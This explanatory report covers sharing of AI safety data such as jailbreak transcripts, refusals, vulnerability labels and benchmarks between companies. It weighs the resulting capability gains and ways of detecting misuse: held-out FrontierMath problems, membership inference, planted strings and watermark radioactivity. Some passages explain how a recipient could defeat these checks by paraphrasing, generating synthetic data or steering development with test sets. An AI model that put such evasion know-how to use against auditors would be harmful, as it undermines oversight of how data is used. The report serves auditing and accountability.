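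Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, got a much worse result from STAR-1, with their model's reasoning average falling from 57.8% to 40.7%. Their learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, was ten times as high as in the earlier study. They also used a different model and benchmarks, and allowed much less text for each answer. The two results show that the effect of a safety dataset depends on the recipient's model and training settings as well as on the data.

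Xie and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to a mismatch in style. Another model or a person usually writes the refusals and the reasoning behind them, and training on this text makes a model drift from its own way of working. When they had the model restate the examples in its own words before training, much of the loss disappeared. With DirectRefusal, the reasoning average after training was 48.7% for the restated examples, compared with 18.5% for the original wording. With STAR-1 the benefit was smaller, 44.1% compared with 40.7%.

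A company that receives refusal examples from a rival would therefore have a legitimate reason to rewrite them, but rewriting also makes the data harder to trace, so a company hiding misuse would do the same.

The same study suggests that a sender can limit how much it shares. Fine-tuning on 10 examples raised the model's average safety score from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. However, the fine-tuned versions answered only 30% to 52% of harmless requests that superficially resembled dangerous ones, while the original model answered all of them. Ten examples may also teach a model little about unusual attacks. Still, a recipient that wants thousands of transcripts only to teach its model to refuse should be able to explain why it needs that many.

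### Prompts without answers

Sending only the attack prompts keeps the rival from imitating the sender's model. Jia and colleagues come close to testing this arrangement, because they also trained their models by reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts. The models wrote their own answers, and a separate reward model scored them.

Average reasoning scores rose slightly, by 1.4 points for one model and 0.8 for the other. Both models also became safer than with ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset. Gains this small are hard to interpret. One of the benchmarks, from the AIME mathematics contest, has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes its score by more than three points. The reward model may also have contributed, since its scores contain information about what makes a good answer that did not come from the prompts.

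Prompts carry more risk when they come with an automatic way to check the answer. In the SecureVibe experiment, the reinforcement learning stage used programming tasks and tests, with no further trajectories from MiniMax. It raised the share of working programs on BaxBench from 36.5% to 41.1%, but did not improve the SWE-bench score. A shared set of hacking tasks with a program that confirms each successful break-in would similarly let a recipient train its model by trial and error, even if the sender supplied no answers.

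### Labelled vulnerabilities

A vulnerability file can also be a list of code samples marked "vulnerable" or "safe". In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such labels to train five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated normal ones. The models were right about 80% of the time on new samples of the same kind.

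The researchers then showed the models pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version, which often differed by only a few lines. Accuracy fell to about 58%, and the models labeled roughly 94% of the repaired functions vulnerable. About 57% of the samples were vulnerable, so always answering "vulnerable" would have been almost as accurate. The models had learned what kind of code tends to have flaws, but could not tell whether a flaw was there.

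Training on the pairs alone did not help much, with accuracy between 56% and 58%. Adding explanations written by a stronger model changed the models' behaviour more. With explanations, the share of repaired functions that Llama 3.1 8B called vulnerable fell from 94% to 65%, but it also missed more real flaws, so its overall accuracy did not improve. The labels and explanations came from the same code, which suggests that the reasoning in a report influences a model more than the verdict does.

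Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, reached a similar result with larger training sets. They fine-tuned three models on five public vulnerability datasets, the biggest with over a million samples, and tested the 15 resulting versions on flaws from the Linux kernel. The best version scored 50.4%, when guessing would give 50%. Before fine-tuning, the same model had scored 11.9%, mainly because it declined to answer most questions, and fine-tuning taught it to commit to an answer.

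Neither study tested general coding, but it would be surprising if labels that failed to teach models to recognise flaws had made them better programmers. Training on them can even erase knowledge. Llama 3.1 became 49 points worse at placing recent vulnerabilities in the right broad category after it was trained on one dataset that had no information about types of flaw.

### Evaluation data

Training on test questions is an old way to get a misleadingly high score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measures the effect for Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Some developers receive far more of the resulting data than others. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps. Arena conversations made up 0% of the training examples for one copy, 30% for another and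 70% for the third.

They then compared each copy with a fixed opponent on 500 difficult questions that Arena users had submitted, using GPT-4o as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy with the most won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the copy with no Arena data scored 66.5%, the copy with 30% Arena data scored 64.4%, and the copy with the most scored 65.9%.

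The gain was large and almost entirely limited to questions like those in the training data. But MMLU might not show an improvement in coding or long conversations. The Arena examples also replaced other training material, including mathematics and code, and losing that material may have offset a small general benefit. An experiment that added the Arena examples to an unchanged training set would give a clearer answer.

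The immediate danger of sharing safety tests is that training on them can make them less reliable. If a company trains a model on a rival's jailbreaks, the model may score very well on similar jailbreaks without being much safer against new ones. Test makers can guard against this by keeping some problems private, as was done with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also points out that developers can benefit from such data without training on it directly. They can adjust the mix of their other training data to match the subjects that come up most often, or use a small sample to generate synthetic data that resembles the original. A rule against training on a shared test set would need to mention both practices, since neither puts the original questions into the training data.

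### Which forms of data carry general skill

Trajectories are the type of safety data most likely to improve a model's general capabilities. They show every step of a successful method, including how to use tools and recover from mistakes. Training on the SecureVibe trajectories improved a model's score on a general coding benchmark. That evidence comes from one student model learning from a stronger teacher, but it is enough to justify stricter terms for trajectories than for other data in a sharing agreement.

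Sharing labels and refusals is much safer for the sender's competitive position. Models trained on labels learned little, even about security, and training on refusals tended to lower general scores. If a recipient mixes ordinary helpful examples into its refusal training and the model improves, those examples may account for all of the improvement, but a sender looking only at the benchmark would attribute it to its own data.

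Training on prompts alone seems to improve general capabilities little when the prompts are short harmful requests, but it can improve them more when the prompts describe a technical task and come with a way to check the solution. The effect of training on evaluation data varies in the same way, and is clearest on tests that closely resemble that data.

The effect of full jailbreak transcripts on capabilities is harder to judge, because none of these studies trained on them. A transcript in which the model reveals one forbidden fact contains little to imitate. But if the model writes a long, competent answer about chemistry or programming, a recipient that trains on that answer is distilling the sender's model. Replacing the answer with a refusal would remove most of the capability gain while still serving the safety purpose.

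### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to train the same model with and without real red-teaming data that one company had shared with another. A simple before-and-after comparison would show whether the model improved, but it would have the same problem with the teacher as SecureVibe. Finding the cause of any improvement would require further versions of the experiment.

One version of the experiment would train a model on the shared data in a permitted way, for example to resist the attacks in it. A second would train on an equal amount of ordinary work by the sender's model, to measure the benefit of imitating that model. A third would pair the shared prompts with answers from the recipient's own model, which would keep the subject the same but remove the sender's outputs. All three would start from the same model and use the same number of training steps, and the researchers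 would test the resulting models on coding, mathematics and long tasks as well as on safety.

If the shared data and the sender's ordinary work both improved coding by three points, while the prompts with in-house answers had no effect, the teacher model would be the likely cause. Senders could then protect themselves by removing their models' outputs from the shared data. If the in-house answers produced the same three-point improvement, the safety work itself would be improving coding, and no purpose restriction could prevent the gain.

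The experiment would have to be fairly large to detect small effects. If scores from repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest found across test runs in SecureVibe, the difference between two averages of *n* runs has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/*n*). Researchers would need 18 runs of each version for a one-point gain to be twice this error. That many runs would be affordable when fine-tuning on a thousand examples. With frontier models, they would also need a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified.

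Before sharing a file, a sender could fine-tune an openly available model on it and see whether general capability scores rose, without needing a rival's cooperation. This would give only a rough estimate, because the recipient's model and settings could produce a different outcome, as the STAR-1 results show. But the sender would learn whether the file's effect was closer to that of a list of labels or that of the hacking trajectories, and could decide which parts to send.

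## FrontierMath: a promise not to train, checked with held-back problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses to test models. OpenAI paid for the problems, has most of the solutions, and promised not to train on them. Epoch withheld the rest of the solutions so that it can check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously well on the problems whose solutions the company has. FrontierMath measures general mathematical skill and is not safety data, but a company that receives a rival's dangerous-capability tests might make the same promise, and the sender could check it the same way.

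### A written contract and a verbal promise

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. These problems make up Tiers 1 to 3, and OpenAI later commissioned 50 harder ones, called Tier 4. Epoch has published 12 of the 350 as samples. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes what OpenAI can see of the rest.

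| | Private problems | OpenAI has problem and solution | OpenAI has problem only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

The restriction on OpenAI was less formal than the one on Epoch. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, described it as "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training", in a statement quoted in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). A verbal promise can be binding, but there is no text to show whether "training" covers training on synthetic problems modelled on the originals, or using the originals to choose between versions of a model. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called bruce asked how confident Epoch was that OpenAI would keep the promise in a broad sense and not just a technical one.

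### The late disclosure

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because their contract barred it from doing so without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI gave permission shortly before 20 December, when it announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored no more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts that Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not yet explain that OpenAI had the problems and solutions.

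In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not been told an AI company was funding the benchmark. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and by the contractor's account most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. One contributor later wrote that the involvement of an industry sponsor had been fairly obvious from the start. Epoch conceded that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but that it had not done so consistently, and Besiroglu apologised.

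Nat McAleese of OpenAI answered that the company had not trained o1 or o3 on the problems or anything derived from or inspired by them, and had not used them to guide the models' development. In remarks that bruce collected, he said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed its training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. This denial goes further than the verbal agreement, and an inspector could check it against download logs and the date when OpenAI chose the version. But OpenAI holds those records, and the denial covers only two models. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose any direct or indirect training on the material, including training on data generated from it.

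Epoch could not test the claim at the time. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on a held-out set it was still developing.

Epoch AI's later tests of OpenAI's models gave different scores from OpenAI's. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several innocent explanations: OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing time, and it tested its models on an earlier set of 180 problems. A better check is to test one model on both the shared and the held-back problems under the same conditions.

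### Scores on visible and held-out problems

A model that has memorised solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions its developer had (the "visible" problems below) than on the held-out ones. Epoch has published this comparison for three OpenAI models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five held-out ones. The results for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The counts below for GPT-5.4 Pro are calculated from percentages Epoch published.

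| Model | Problems | Visible, solved | Held out, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

Epoch saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, and judged neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's two gaps statistically significant. Of those two, only the gap in Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction that memorising would produce.

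The held-out problems are more secret in Tier 4 than in Tiers 1 to 3. In Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI has the questions and lacks only Epoch's solutions. A company determined to cheat could have its own mathematicians or models solve the 53 questions and train on those answers too, which would shrink the gap. OpenAI never received the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems, but Epoch has to send a model the questions in order to test it. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website, so the questions (though not the answers) passed through OpenAI's servers. With an openly available model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Epoch avoided sending the developer the questions by running the model on another company's computers "for data security".

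### How large a gap has to be

The usual way to judge the 10-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 is a two-proportion test. It starts by supposing that GPT-5.4 Pro is equally good at both sets, in which case the best estimate of its success rate is its overall score:

(123 + 22) / (237 + 53) = 145/290 = 0.50

Even then, luck would make the two scores differ. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such a difference, is

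√(0.50 × 0.50 × (1/237 + 1/53)) = √(0.25 × 0.0231) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points. The observed gap is 51.9 − 41.5 = 10.4 points, which is 10.4 / 7.6 ≈ 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 17% of the time. Researchers conventionally want that figure below 5%, which requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 points. Epoch was therefore right to call the result insignificant.

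The result does not show that the gap is zero, however. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point disadvantage on the visible problems to a 25-point advantage. To have an 80% chance of finding a real effect, Epoch would need the true gap to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 7.6 ≈ 21 points

If the true gap were 10 percentage points, the test would detect it only about one time in four. Ten percent of the 237 problems is about 24, so a model could have memorised 24 solutions it could not have worked out itself and still pass about three times in four.

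The test is weak mainly because the held-out set is small. Dividing the 290 problems evenly would have lowered the smallest reliably detectable gap only to about 16 points. To detect a 10-point gap reliably, Epoch would need about 390 problems in each set. Running the model many times would average out random variation in its answers, but would not change which problems happened to be in each set.

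### Two sets of unequal difficulty

The Tier 4 results suggest that the sets differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 30 points higher on the problems OpenAI had never received. The same calculation gives a probability of about 3% for a gap this large, and an exact test, which suits such small sets better, gives about 7%. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the exact test gives about 3%. The two results are not independent, because the models are related and attempted the same 48 problems. But memorising cannot explain a gap in this direction, so the most likely explanation is that the 20 held-out problems are easier for these models.

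Problem-writers can't easily prevent such a difference, since they may misjudge how hard a problem will be for a model. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the paper.

An easier held-out set makes the Tier 4 results less reassuring than they look. Suppose a model that had not trained on the visible problems would score 40 points higher on the held-out problems than on the visible ones. A model that had memorised three of the 28 visible solutions would still score about 30 points higher on the held-out problems, so nobody would suspect it.

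Epoch could correct for this by giving both sets to a model from a developer without access, and subtracting that model's gap from OpenAI's:

(OpenAI visible − OpenAI held out) − (rival visible − rival held out)

If the rival scored 15% on the visible problems and 55% on the held-out ones, its gap would be −40 points. OpenAI's model, with a gap of −30, would then have an unexplained advantage of 10 points on the visible problems. With only 48 problems, 10 points could easily be luck, but Epoch could make the same comparison on the 290 problems of Tiers 1 to 3. Both models would attempt the same problems, so some of the luck would cancel out. The estimate would be at least as precise as the test of OpenAI's model alone if the two models got different results on no more than about a quarter of the problems.

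The rival would have to be about as strong as OpenAI's model and have a similar mix of mathematical skills. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was a good candidate because it solved one fewer Tier 4 problem than GPT-5 Pro in the same round of tests. Epoch is free to publish such a comparison without OpenAI's cooperation, but in these posts it gave the split only for OpenAI's models.

### After the June 2026 correction

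On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a new version of the benchmark after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the remaining problems. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking changed little.

The old errors could provide a sharper test for memorising. If the official answer to a problem was wrong, a model could win the point by memorising that answer but not by solving the problem correctly. A model may occasionally make the same mistake as a problem's author, but should not do so often. Epoch could check its earlier runs to see whether OpenAI's models gave the wrong official answers to visible problems more often than other companies' models did.

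Anthropic, which has no access to the private problems, took the lead on the corrected benchmark. Its Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for the company's new model, against 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. A company can evidently lead the benchmark without seeing the problems, but the ranking doesn't show how OpenAI's models would have done without access.

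These later results give one total for each tier and don't separate visible from held-out problems. Separating them would no longer help much for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems, so its scores on the two sets can differ by only a few points. Epoch would need harder problems to keep checking the promise this way.

### Transferable skill and steering

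Memorising is only one of the things a sender might worry about. A simple model of the scores has two parts:

visible score = skill + memorised solutions

held-out score = skill

A general improvement in skill raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out, whatever its source. Suppose OpenAI trained on all 237 solutions, and its model memorised none of them but learned a better way to approach number theory. If its scores on both sets rose from 42% to 47%, the gap would stay at zero. The model would pass the check even though OpenAI had broken its promise and gained a general capability. Such a gain is plausible, since the models trained on hacking trajectories in the CTF-Dojo experiment improved on benchmarks that were not in their training data.

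Only the developer could detect whether training on the solutions improved the model's skill on other problems, by training the same model with and without them. Other statistical tests for training data check for traces of particular examples, so they do not measure this gain either.

Epoch's comparison would also miss most uses of the problems to steer development. Suppose again that a team tests sixteen versions of a model and keeps the best, this time using the 237 visible problems. If some versions really are better at mathematics, the team will probably keep one of those, and its held-out score will be high too. If all sixteen are equally good, luck will raise the winner's visible score by about six points on average, even if each version's luck is independent of the others', which is far below the 21 points that Epoch could reliably detect. Besiroglu's description of the agreement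 mentions only training, so OpenAI could arguably do this without breaking its promise.

Held-out tests can expose a breach only if the restriction bans training altogether, and the Frontier Model Forum lets members train their models to resist the jailbreaks they receive. A sender could give a rival 800 of its 1,000 jailbreaks, keep 200, and later try all of them on the rival's model. With success rates near 50%, this test would reliably detect a gap of about 11 percentage points between the shared and withheld jailbreaks. But the gap would show only that the rival had used the jailbreaks and that its defences did not carry over well to new ones.

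### How much a validation set is worth

Developers routinely set aside problems, called a validation set, to compare versions of a model. OpenAI's defenders could reply that such a set is easy to replace, since the company could have hired mathematicians to write other problems or set aside some it already had. If so, using FrontierMath to guide development would have saved OpenAI some time and money but made its models little better. Anthropic's lead in June 2026 fits this view.

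Critics answer that well-checked problems of this difficulty were scarce in 2024. They also point out that a company with its own copy can run the test at any time, on small experimental models as well as finished ones. The scores Epoch publishes after each release come too late to guide decisions made during development. Both sides could be right about different periods, since the problems may have been a useful advantage for a few months, until other developers had comparable sets.

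The defence is weaker for data from a rival's safety team. OpenAI could order more mathematics problems, but a company can't so easily order a collection of attacks that its own testers never thought of.

OpenAI also had a selfish reason not to train on the problems, because a company that trains on its own test can no longer use it to measure progress. This gives Epoch some grounds to trust the promise not to train. It doesn't give Epoch grounds to trust that OpenAI won't use the problems to guide development, since that also requires the test to stay informative.

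Epoch AI has changed the terms of access for its newer benchmarks. One consists of unsolved problems with programs that check proposed solutions. On its *FrontierMath* page for that set, Epoch AI promises to offer these programs to everyone on the same terms, for a fee. Another, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), consists of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, so no company could receive the solutions in advance. Developers can still use these tests to guide their work, but no single sponsor has exclusive access. A sender of safety data can copy this approach only in part, because giving everyone access to working jailbreaks would also give them to attackers.

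## Detecting from a model or its training records that data was used

Epoch could compare scores on two sets of problems because every FrontierMath problem has a right answer. Most jailbreak transcripts have no right answer, but a sender can still measure how well the recipient's model predicts their text. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it trained on, and an outsider can sometimes detect the improvement. An auditor with access to the recipient's training records can look there directly for evidence that the transcripts were used.

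### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether particular data was in a model's training set. Most versions start from the loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Its average loss on a text of *n* tokens is

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, describe the loss on a token as the model's "surprise" at seeing it.

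A low loss is weak evidence by itself, because any decent model predicts a cliché well. Better tests use a reference model, which is as similar as possible to the suspect model but did not train on the text:

score = L(reference) − L(suspect)

If the score is above a threshold, the tester concludes that the suspect model trained on the text. A sender who is about to accuse a rival needs a threshold that rarely flags unused text. The most useful figure is therefore the share of training texts that a test catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of unused texts. Researchers also report the AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random unused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

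Tests for whether a text was in a model's training data lost credibility in 2024. Many had looked accurate only because researchers had compared older texts, which the models had trained on, with newer ones, which differ in topic and style. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) recounts that classifiers beat the published tests without using the model at all. On fairer comparisons, most tests did barely better than guessing.

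It was unclear whether those tests were badly designed or large models retain too little about each text. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters and compared each model they tested with 128 reference models (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). When the tested model had seen its training data once, as is usual in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Tests that need much less computation reach a similar AUC on average. Shi, Xiang and colleagues ran 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and the best two averaged 0.68 (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Curated mathematics problems were considerably easier to detect than other text.

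Banaei and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, inserting one document, chosen by coin toss, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The official model was an ideal reference because it was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from these substitutions. Among documents that were new to the model and appeared once, the test detected 3.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a refined score detected 8.8%.

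The researchers also found that training on similar text can be mistaken for training on the text being tested. Scientific papers they had never inserted became easier to predict, by 0.042 units of loss per token, because the model had trained on other papers. Including a particular paper lowered its loss by only about 0.023 more. If a rival's model predicts a sender's jailbreaks unusually well, the rival may just have trained on many jailbreaks of its own.

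### Fine-tuned models

Detection works much better when a company fine-tunes a model on a small dataset over several passes. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at tokens where the model's first guess is wrong, because training has little left to change where the guess is already correct. For these tokens, they add up how much fine-tuning raised the probability of some correct tokens and divide this by how much it lowered the probability of others.

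| Study | Training | Training texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Banaei and colleagues | Document seen once among 50 billion tokens | 3.8% (8.8% with the refined score) |
| Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning, average of eleven datasets | 14.6% |
| Ilić and colleagues | Fine-tuning of a small set of added weights (LoRA), 7-billion-parameter model | 17.6% |
| Ilić and colleagues | Fine-tuning of all weights, same model | 99.0% |

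The last two rows come from the same model and the same collection of news articles. Many developers already use LoRA because it needs less computing power, so a recipient that switches to it would escape most of the detection without intending to.

The 99% figure also depends on having the model from just before fine-tuning, which Ilić and colleagues used as their reference. A sender would seldom have that version. Anyone can download it if the model is openly available, but only the company has it if the model is commercial. A sender can use some other model as a reference, but the score will be noisier.

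### Dataset inference

A test that is too weak to show whether one transcript was used can still be informative about a set of 1,000. Suppose the sender tests every transcript at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the test catches 3.8% of those used. It will flag about 38 transcripts if the recipient trained on all of them and about 10 if it trained on none. With no training, the count would rarely exceed 20 by chance, so a count near 38 is good evidence that the recipient trained on the set, even though the sender can't tell which flags are correct. But the false-positive rate also has to be 1% for jailbreak transcripts, and the result for scientific papers shows how easily it might not be.

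Dataset inference pools weak signals over a collection in this way. To deal with the problem of related training data, the sender can copy the coin tosses. It prepares jailbreaks in pairs of similar length, style and difficulty, tosses a coin for each pair, shares one and keeps the other. After the recipient releases a model, the sender calculates

D = average of (score of shared text − score of withheld text)

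Training on other people's jailbreaks should raise both scores about equally, so *D* stays near zero unless the recipient used the shared ones. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs with their ideal reference model for an 80% chance of detecting use and a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs with a reference model retrained on the same data in another order, and 87 with the publicly released version from before that stage of training. After the full sequence of further training that turned the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

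A sender with 1,000 jailbreaks could spare 87 pairs, but the inserted documents averaged more than 5,000 tokens, and short prompts would give a weaker signal. A recipient might also train on only a fraction *f* of the shared texts, which would shrink *D* to *f* times its size and multiply the number of pairs required by roughly 1/*f*². Training on half the file would require about 350 pairs instead of 87, and training on a tenth would require 8,700.

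Chatbot companies often return text without the probabilities behind it, so researchers have designed versions of dataset inference that work without them. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses a model's answers, but fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the suspect model on part of the dataset and measuring how its output changes on the rest. The output should change more if the model once trained on the data and partly forgot it than if it never trained on it. The sender could do this with a rival's model only if the rival sells fine-tuning as a service, and the sender would have to upload its data to the rival's servers.

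### Planted strings

All these tests have to estimate how a model would treat the text if it had not trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) describes how the sender can avoid this by planting a randomly chosen string. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) uses the same idea.

The sender generates 100 random strings of equal length, picks one at random to hide in the shared file, and keeps the other 99 secret. When the recipient releases a model, the sender measures its loss on all 100 strings and ranks them. If the recipient did not train on the file, the model does not depend on which string was planted, so the planted string has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of having the lowest loss.

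This figure holds for any model, whatever else it trained on, because the randomness comes from the sender's draw. The sender doesn't need a reference model, but it does need to prove which string it planted. Otherwise it could look at the ranking first and claim to have planted the top string. To prove its choice, it can deposit a sealed record with a third party before sending the file.

One chance in 100 is thin evidence for accusing a competitor. A Forum member that tests all five other members this way has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵). Several strings, each drawn from its own pool of 100, give much stronger results. If the sender plants two and both come first, the chance is 1 in 10,000. They needn't all come first. With ten strings, the chance that at least *k* come first without training on the file is

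| Planted strings that come first, out of ten | Chance without training on the file |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | about 1 in 10 |
| At least 2 | about 1 in 230 |
| At least 3 | about 1 in 8,800 |

The sender can also average the strings' ranks, which helps when the trace is too faint to put any string first. An unused string has an average rank of 50.5 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 28.9, so the average rank of 20 unused strings has a standard error of 28.9/√20 ≈ 6.5. If the 20 planted strings average 35, they are 2.4 standard errors better than chance, a result that unused strings would produce less than 1% of the time. The sender must choose which scoring method to use before it sees the results.

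Sending a different string to each recipient would also help the sender find out whose copy was used to train a model. But a random string in a conversation looks like junk, and an engineer cleaning the file may delete it. The sender could instead invent 100 plausible names for a company mentioned in a transcript and pick one at random. A short name is harder to spot, but the model probably retains less of it.

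The order of the questions in a shared test set can also provide evidence that a model was trained on it. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* describes an earlier method in which the owner shuffles a test set before releasing it and later checks whether a model predicts the released order better than other random orders. This method adds nothing to the file that a recipient could delete, but a recipient can destroy the evidence by shuffling the questions before training.

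### Watermarked transcripts

A jailbreak transcript contains answers from the sender's model, and the sender can watermark those answers as the model writes them. In a common type of watermark, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" at each position, and the model slightly favours green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate how unlikely that total would be in text without the watermark.

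A model trained on such answers picks up a faint version of the same preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this effect radioactivity and tests for it in models fine-tuned on instructions and answers that a watermarked model wrote. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a test detected watermarked training text with a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A model without such training would give so strong a result less than once in 100,000 tests. The sender can run the test on text that the suspect model writes, without seeing the model's probabilities.

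A thousand transcripts would make up 5% of a fine-tuning run with 20,000 examples of similar length. In a run with a million examples, they would make up 0.1%, and the watermark's trace could be too faint to find. The sender should also use a separate watermark key for shared files. If its public chatbot uses the same key, a rival's model may have absorbed the watermark from chatbot answers that customers posted on the web.

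### How a recipient can lose or remove the traces

A recipient can remove most of this evidence deliberately or lose it during ordinary data preparation. The table lists the likely effects.

| Test | No access to probabilities | Removal of duplicates | Paraphrase | Synthetic data made from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Standard versions don't work | Weakens it | Mostly defeats it | Defeats it |
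| Dataset inference | Weaker versions remain | Weakens it | Weakens it severely | Probably defeats it |
| Planted strings | Ranking doesn't work | Defeats repeated strings | Defeats it | Defeats it |
| Watermark | Still works | Little effect | Weakens or removes it | Removes it if another model writes the text |

Repetition makes a text easy to detect, but developers remove duplicates because they waste computing time. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the test detected most documents once the model had seen them between four and eight times. A sender might therefore put the same planted string in fifty transcripts, but an ordinary cleaning program could easily find it. Fifty different strings would survive cleaning, but each would leave a weaker trace.

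Paraphrasing evades most membership tests because they depend on exact wording rather than meaning, as Shi and colleagues point out. Generating synthetic data removes more evidence than paraphrasing does. If the recipient's model writes 50,000 new attacks based on the 1,000 it received, the new file contains neither the planted strings nor the sender's watermark. The Forum agreement allows members to generate synthetic data for safety work, so generating it need not look suspicious.

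A recipient could restore an auditor's access to the probabilities without revealing its model's weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol based on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The recipient first commits to its model by publishing a code that fits only those weights. The auditor then chooses some text, and the recipient proves what the model's loss on it is. In a prototype tested on separate operations, not a complete audit, the main operations for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds to prove. At that rate, ranking 100 strings one at a time would take about three and a half hours. The auditor would also have to make sure that the committed model was the one the recipient sells, and the recipient would see all 100 strings, so the sender could not use them again.

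### Use and purpose

Even a perfect result from these tests would show only that a model was trained on the data, not for what purpose. If ten planted strings all ranked first in a Forum member's model, the member could still reply that it had trained on the jailbreaks to make the model safer, which the agreement allows.

A stricter agreement could let the recipient train a separate filter, but not its main model, on the transcripts. If the main model then ranked the planted strings first, that would be evidence of a breach, whatever the engineers intended.

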